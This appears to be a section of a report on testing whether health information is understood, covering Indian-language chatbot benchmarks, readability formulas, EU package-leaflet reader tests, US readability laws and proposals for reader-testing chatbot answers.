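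Most of the tests described so far start with the researchers' idea of a good answer. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) first consulted five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots and some of which work with rural and low-income communities. The researchers used their advice to build Samiksha, a set of 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam with a method for rating LLMs' answers.

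The organisations wanted the AI to begin by asking for missing details, since people often leave out something important. They wanted it to use familiar language and give enough information to be useful without overwhelming the reader. It should reassure people without ordering them about, and avoid jumping to a diagnosis. They also wanted it to take account of the person's family and social situation, handle dialects and direct people to nearby care when they need it.

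A readability formula could help with only one of these requests, the one for familiar language, and only partly. It might even discourage writers from meeting the others, because advice that addresses a mother-in-law's objections, for example, needs more clauses.

The organisations disagreed on some points. One thought a slightly optimistic answer could be useful if it also sent the person to a clinic, while another put complete facts and references first. They also reported that community health workers liked short answers, whereas patients and carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones. A single target for length or grade level would therefore suit one of these groups but not the other. One organisation's chatbot had failed because health workers found it easier to ask a colleague or search the web, a reason unrelated to its wording.

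The raters judged whether each reply was clear, helpful, accurate and complete, answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no". Each LLM gave only one reply per question, so the raters could not judge how well it followed up on missing details. The clarity rating measures how easy the replies seemed to understand, and nobody tested what the raters had understood.

The people who wrote the questions also differed from many of those the organisations serve. All 15 were between 19 and 36, used chatbots regularly, and were native speakers of one of the three languages. Fourteen had been to university, and twelve were also among the 23 raters. They knew the local customs, and their questions cover family pressure, fasting and papaya leaves as a treatment for dengue. But if a graduate finds a Kannada answer clear, that doesn't show whether a farmer with four years of school would.

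Hamna and colleagues also had two LLMs, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, rate the same answers. The LLMs' ratings correlated with people's at about 0.13, compared with 0.56 for the best LLM judge of the English science summaries. The comparison is rough, because the texts and scales differed and the LLMs gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which leaves little variation to correlate. People were stricter about missing information, subtle mistakes and awkward language. Good results in English may not carry over to other languages, so developers who plan to replace a readability formula with an LLM judge should check the judge's ratings against those of readers of the language concerned.

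### A health wearable tested on students

A project in Pakistan developed a tool for people with low literacy, but its evidence comes from a very different group. In *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (low- and middle-income countries), Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues (2026) describe a screenless wristband they built from about $13 in parts. The band sends measurements such as heart rate to an LLM, which explains them on WhatsApp and accepts questions by text or voice.

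Twenty university students aged 19 to 29 wore the device for four days each. Their average rating of their own understanding of health data rose from 3.05 out of 5 beforehand to 3.60 afterwards. The study had no comparison group and did not test comprehension. The students might have felt better informed after paying attention to their pulse for four days with any device.

The researchers deliberately chose digitally skilled students so that trouble with the technology would not obscure the effect of the explanations. This is reasonable for an early trial, and they plan a larger one with 60 people at different levels of literacy. But they already suggest in the abstract that the results point to a practical way of improving health literacy in poorer settings, which a trial of 20 students can't show.

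A clear explanation doesn't help if the number in it is wrong. On a standard set of recordings, the LLM's heart-rate estimates were off by an average of 12 beats per minute, compared with 22 for the conventional software. The LLM also gave an estimate every time, which the conventional software did not. With an error of that size, a user could understand every word of a WhatsApp message and still believe her resting pulse was 84 when it was 72.

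### English formulas in other languages

Several of these projects work in languages that the common readability formulas were not designed for. The maternity study avoided this problem by scoring English answers.

Samiksha supplies a good example of what goes wrong. One of its Malayalam questions means "Is it true that the mind becomes calmer when morning exercise becomes a habit?" The English version has 14 words and 21 syllables. The Malayalam has nine words and about 32 syllables, because Malayalam packs into one word what English spreads over several. Its last word, *sheriyaano*, means "is it right?" The Flesch–Kincaid grades are:

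English: 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × (21 ÷ 14) − 15.59 ≈ 7.6

Malayalam: 0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × (32 ÷ 9) − 15.59 ≈ 29.9

Leaving out the very short vowels at the ends of some Malayalam words would still give a grade above 24. Reading an ordinary question from a chatbot user thus appears to require more than twenty years of school.

The Flesch–Kincaid grade is meaningless for Malayalam text because Kincaid and colleagues fitted the formula to English, in which long words are often rare or technical. In Malayalam, a long word may be a common verb with a few endings. Dale–Chall would not work either, because its word list is in English. Translating the list would not solve this, because a familiar English word may have only a formal equivalent in another language, and vice versa.

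Translating the answer into English and scoring the translation would not help either, because the score would measure the translator's choice of words. The patient would read the original Hindi, which can be stiff and bookish even when the English translation is simple.

A proper formula for Malayalam or Kannada would need new weights based on comprehension tests with readers of that language. The new weights would prevent absurd grades such as 29.9, but the formula could still miss real improvements, as the Italian formula did in the Turin trial.

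Many Indians combine Hindi and English in one sentence, and a medical answer may keep words such as "BP" or "scan" because people use them. A readability formula for either language would misjudge such a sentence. An editor might also misjudge it and replace "BP" with a pure Hindi term that patients have never heard at a clinic.

### Scores for spoken advice

Much of what readability formulas count is missing from speech. Speech has no full stops, so the average sentence length of a phone call depends on where the person or program transcribing it puts them. The same words can be easy or hard to follow depending on the speaker's accent and speed, the quality of the line, and noise and distractions in the room. A listener also can't look back at the start of a long instruction. These differences may partly explain why none of the formulas predicted how many questions listeners answered correctly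 in Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of text and audio.

Designers can still use some of the reasoning behind the formulas. FormBharo asks one short question at a time, which means callers don't have to remember much. Designers need to find out from callers whether a question is short enough.

Unlike a leaflet, a phone service could use teach-back after giving advice, because the caller is already talking. For example, it could ask the caller when she will take the tablets or what would make her go to hospital. The speech recogniser would transcribe some correct answers wrongly, so a person who speaks the caller's dialect should listen to a sample of the recordings before anyone relies on the results.

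## European medicine leaflets, which must be tested on readers

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the European Union must consult patients about the leaflet that goes in the box. *Labelling and package leaflet*, the part of EU medicines law that covers packaging, requires the leaflet to reflect "consultations with target patient groups". This duty applies to all medicines approved since 30 October 2005. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) also requires the leaflet to enable people to act appropriately, with a health professional's help if necessary.

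The directive does not say how to consult patients, but the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes one way (copy hosted by Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM, 2025). A company interviews at least 20 people, without using a readability formula, and checks whether they can find the important information, understand it and say what they would do.

### How the test works

1. The company decides what patients most need to know, such as what the medicine is for, how to take it, and its warnings and significant side effects.
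2. It writes 12 to 15 questions on these points, with the correct answers. The questions use different words from the leaflet and follow a different order.
3. It recruits people who could imagine needing the medicine, but no doctors, nurses or pharmacists. Three to six of them try out the questions first.
4. An interviewer gives each person the leaflet as it will look in the box, asks the questions aloud, and notes where people get lost. People find the information and then explain it in their own words. Each interview lasts 45 minutes at most.
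5. The company revises the leaflet to fix the problems, then tests it on new people until a group of ten does well enough.
6. It tests the same version on ten more people.

The company sends the regulator its questions, people's answers, the interviewer's notes and every version of the leaflet it tested.

This procedure avoids several weaknesses of the studies described earlier. People who read poorly do not have to read the questions. They also can't answer just by matching words, which may have helped some participants in Google's trial of simplified texts. But because people keep the leaflet in front of them, the test does not measure what they would remember the next day.

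The company also writes the questions for its own test, and it wants to pass. The Commission tells companies not to ensure success by writing trivial questions. Regulators can check the questions, but they may not always notice when a hard topic is missing.

### Sixteen people out of twenty

A leaflet passes if, for each question, 90% of participants find the information and 90% of those understand it. With 20 participants, 18 must find it and 16 must understand it (90% of 18 is 16.2, which the guideline rounds down).

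Twenty people is a small sample. If 16 of them succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate among similar readers runs from about 56% to 94%. The table shows how often a leaflet would pass on a single question, given the percentage of all readers who could answer it.

| Readers who could answer | Chance that at least 16 of 20 do |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |
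| 95% | Over 99% |

An instruction that 30% of readers would get wrong therefore has about a one-in-four chance of passing. Repeated testing raises the risk. If the company tested that instruction on three groups of ten without improving it, there would be a 76% chance that at least one group had eight or more correct answers. The final ten people guard against this, because the company can't choose them for having done well.

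A leaflet must pass on every question, which makes the test harder than the table suggests. If 90% of readers could answer each of 15 questions, and the results on different questions were independent, the leaflet would pass all 15 only about half the time. If 95% could answer each question, it would pass about 96% of the time. The results are not independent, because the same people answer every question, but a company that wants to pass the first time still needs a leaflet that well over 80% of participants understand.

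The test is best at finding faults. If six of the first ten people think they should double the dose after missing one, that small sample is enough to show the writer that the sentence has to change. A readability score could not reveal that mistake or show whether the new sentence fixed it.

### Who the twenty people are

The Commission advises but does not require companies to try to include people who find written information difficult and people who don't use written documents at work. It reasons that if the least able readers can use the information, it will help everyone. The Commission does not mention rural people in its recruitment advice, although some of the places it suggests, such as community centres and older people's meeting points, also exist in villages.

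A company that follows the advice could still pass with a leaflet that its weakest readers do not understand. The 16 who succeed can be the same people on every question, so the other four could fail every question without affecting the result. About one adult in four across the OECD has literacy at Level 1 or below, so a representative group of 20 would include about five such people. The leaflet would pass even if four of those five understood nothing, as long as everyone else succeeded.

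The prescription-label study by Davis, Wolf and colleagues shows how much a test's result can depend on which readers are recruited. If the standard were 80% correct, four of the five labels would pass among patients who read at grade 9 or above, but only two would pass among those who read at grade 6 or below. All five would meet a readability target of grade 4.

A simple improvement would be to test 20 weak readers as a separate group and apply the same standard. Recruiting them would take more work because the company would have to give them a short reading test, but the results would be much more relevant to the patients most likely to misread the leaflet.

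Companies normally need to test a leaflet in only one European language, then translate the tested version into the others. The Commission asks for careful translations that are not too literal, but nobody has to check whether readers understand the translations. Companies can also rely on tests of similar leaflets, such as one for a medicine of the same class, if they can justify doing so.

### Whether tested leaflets are easier to understand

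The best evidence for testing is that it finds problems reviewers miss. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* describes a user test of a different document, the summary in which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains how it assessed a medicine. Although a patient reviews each summary for plain language before publication, people in the study had trouble finding and understanding the key messages. The researchers then added headings and bullet points, replaced difficult words and split long sentences, and the revised version performed well.

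The study shows that asking patients whether a text seems clear is a poor substitute for asking them what it means. It does not show that word and sentence length are irrelevant, because some of the changes would also improve a readability score.

In a 2017 report, more than eleven years after the testing rule took effect, the European Commission concluded that the language of medicine leaflets was often too complex and their design was not always user-friendly. It found that older people and those with low literacy were at a particular disadvantage.

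Testing may still have helped, because the leaflets might have been worse without it. Companies also have limited freedom to act on what they learn, because the law lists what a leaflet must contain and official templates set out much of the structure. A company that finds its leaflet too long can't leave out the rare side effects, for example. The evidence supports testing as a way to improve a particular text, but it doesn't show that a leaflet that has passed is easy for most patients, let alone weak readers.

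### The rules after 2026

The EU has just replaced the directive with a new law, which the European Parliament approved on 25 November 2026. The law will enter into force on 23 December, but most of it will not apply until December 2028 (EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026)). The duty to consult patients was still in the February 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), which repeats the old wording exactly.

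The same text would require companies to provide a leaflet both on paper and electronically, but a country could choose to have only electronic ones, as long as patients could get a free printed copy on request. BEUC (2025), a European consumer organisation, had argued for keeping paper because electronic leaflets are hard to use for people with few digital skills or limited internet access. Some rural patients have both problems, and if their country chose only electronic leaflets, they would need to know that they could request a printed copy.

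The testing method has hardly changed. The February 2026 edition of *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet*, from the Croatian regulator HALMED, still refers companies to the 2009 guideline. Some regulators want reader tests for more than leaflets. OGYEI's *User/readability testing* (2017), which the Hungarian regulator updated in June 2026, encourages companies to test the extra safety materials that accompany some medicines.

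This testing does not cover a chatbot's version of a leaflet. A patient can photograph a leaflet that was tested on 20 people and ask a chatbot to simplify it, but the new text will not have been tested on anyone.

### Why American lawmakers chose a score

Some American laws use a readability formula instead. In the late 1970s the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, wrote a model law requiring life and health insurance policies to score at least 40 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale. Many states adopted a version of it, some with a higher minimum. Connecticut's law on consumer contracts lets businesses comply by meeting a list of limits, including an average of fewer than 22 words per sentence and fewer than 1.55 syllables per word.

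These standards are lenient. A contract exactly at Connecticut's two limits would have a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 11.3. An insurance policy with 22 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word would score 40.7 for Reading Ease and pass the model law, even though its Flesch–Kincaid grade would be about 13, which is first-year college level. The average letter from the UK eye clinics described earlier would also pass easily, although nearly all of those letters were harder to read than recommended.

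An insurer could also pass by shortening its sentences while keeping the same words. At the same 1.7 syllables per word, a policy whose sentences averaged 35 words would score about 27, and cutting the average to 22 words would be enough to pass. The model law also lets insurers exclude medical terms and words defined in the policy from the calculation, though those may be the words that policyholders most need explained.

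Lawmakers had good reasons to want a score, though. Businesses worried that a general duty to write clearly would expose them to lawsuits over what "clear" meant. With a score, a company can check a document before printing it, an officer can certify the result, and a state with a small staff can handle thousands of forms. A reader test costs more, and people can dispute its questions and participants. A low minimum score can also stop the worst drafting, which is a modest use of a formula to rank texts.

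The United States also tests some medicine labels on readers. For medicines sold without a prescription, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2010 on label comprehension studies, in which people read a label and answer questions about when and how to use the product. The FDA recommends including people with low literacy. The use of reader tests therefore depends on more than whether the regulator is European or American. Regulators seem more willing to call for these tests when a misunderstanding could poison someone.

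### Two checklists

Health organisations that can't test every document on readers can use a checklist, which covers more than a readability formula does. One is the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), which Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach published in 2014 for the US health agency AHRQ. A rater checks a printed document against 24 items, 17 on whether people can understand it and 7 on whether they can tell what to do. The score is the percentage of relevant items that the document meets.

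One item is whether the reader has to do any calculations. The label "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" would fail this item. Other items cover everyday language, explanations of medical terms, the order of information, and whether the document breaks an action into steps.

PEMAT's developers checked it against the comprehension of 47 consumers. People scored 76% on the materials that were easier to act on and 63% on the others. The better materials had a clear advantage in understandability for only one of the two topics. Materials with higher reading grades also tended to do worse, both with consumers and on PEMAT. This gives the readability formulas some support, so this small study can't show that PEMAT predicts comprehension better than a reading grade does.

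The Clear Communication Index, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has 20 items and a score out of 100, with 90 as the pass mark. It emphasizes the message. Raters check whether the document has one main message, puts it first, and explains what the numbers mean and what experts do not yet know. Most of the evidence for the Index comes from comparing original documents with versions revised to score higher. Those comparisons can show that the Index's advice is useful, but not that a document scoring 85 is easier to understand than one scoring 75.

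Both checklists depend on what the rater thinks readers know. A nurse may consider "dose" an everyday word, although a third of the weakest readers in the prescription-label research could not recognise and pronounce it. An LLM could fill in either checklist for thousands of chatbot answers, but as with other LLM judges, someone would have to compare its ratings with what readers understood. The checklists are probably most useful for improving a draft before the reader test.

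### Testing a chatbot's answers

A leaflet stays the same after its test, while a chatbot may word its answer differently for every patient. Developers can't test every answer, but they could test a sample using most of the European procedure.

The developer could start with the most common questions and those where a misunderstanding would do the most harm, such as how much paracetamol a child can have or when bleeding in pregnancy is an emergency. It would then decide what a person must know after reading the answer. For each question, 20 people could each read a different answer that the chatbot had generated separately. If all 20 read the same answer, the developer would learn little about the chatbot's other answers to that question.

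Twenty answers are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If one answer in 20 contains a misleading instruction, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the developer would need about 3,000 answers to reach 95%. It makes more sense for software and medical staff to search large samples for errors and missing warnings, and for readers to test a smaller number of the answers that pass.

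The pass mark may also need to be higher. Under the European standard, a leaflet can pass even if four in 20 people fail to answer a question. That may be tolerable for a question about how to store a medicine, but not for one about when to call an ambulance. For a few instructions of this kind, a developer could have the chatbot insert fixed wording that has already passed a reader test, which would avoid the problem of changing answers.

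Some participants should also type or speak their own questions. In the Oxford trial, people often left out important details, which a test of finished answers wouldn't detect. Simulated users can help find faults beforehand, but they can't replace the 20 people.

Researchers have tried or proposed parts of this. Krenn and colleagues recommend comprehension tests with lay people. The study of AI explanations of medical notes sampled repeated answers but compared only their readability scores. Mittal and colleagues retested their WhatsApp chatbots after changing them, but with simulated users.

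Model updates are harder to deal with. European rules require a company to consult patients again after significant changes to a leaflet, but usually not after small edits. A new model should count as a significant change because it can change every answer at once, even if the developer leaves the instructions alone. Repeating the test with 20 people would reveal a serious new problem, such as half of them misreading a dose, but would probably miss a fall in understanding from 90% to 80%. To have a good chance of detecting that fall, a developer would need to test about 200 people on the old model and another 200 on the new one.

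A developer that updates its model every few weeks could not do that for every question, but it could do it for two or three of the most dangerous ones and use groups of 20 for the rest. Twenty 45-minute interviews take 15 hours, which is not much work for the developer of a chatbot that gives medical advice to thousands of people.
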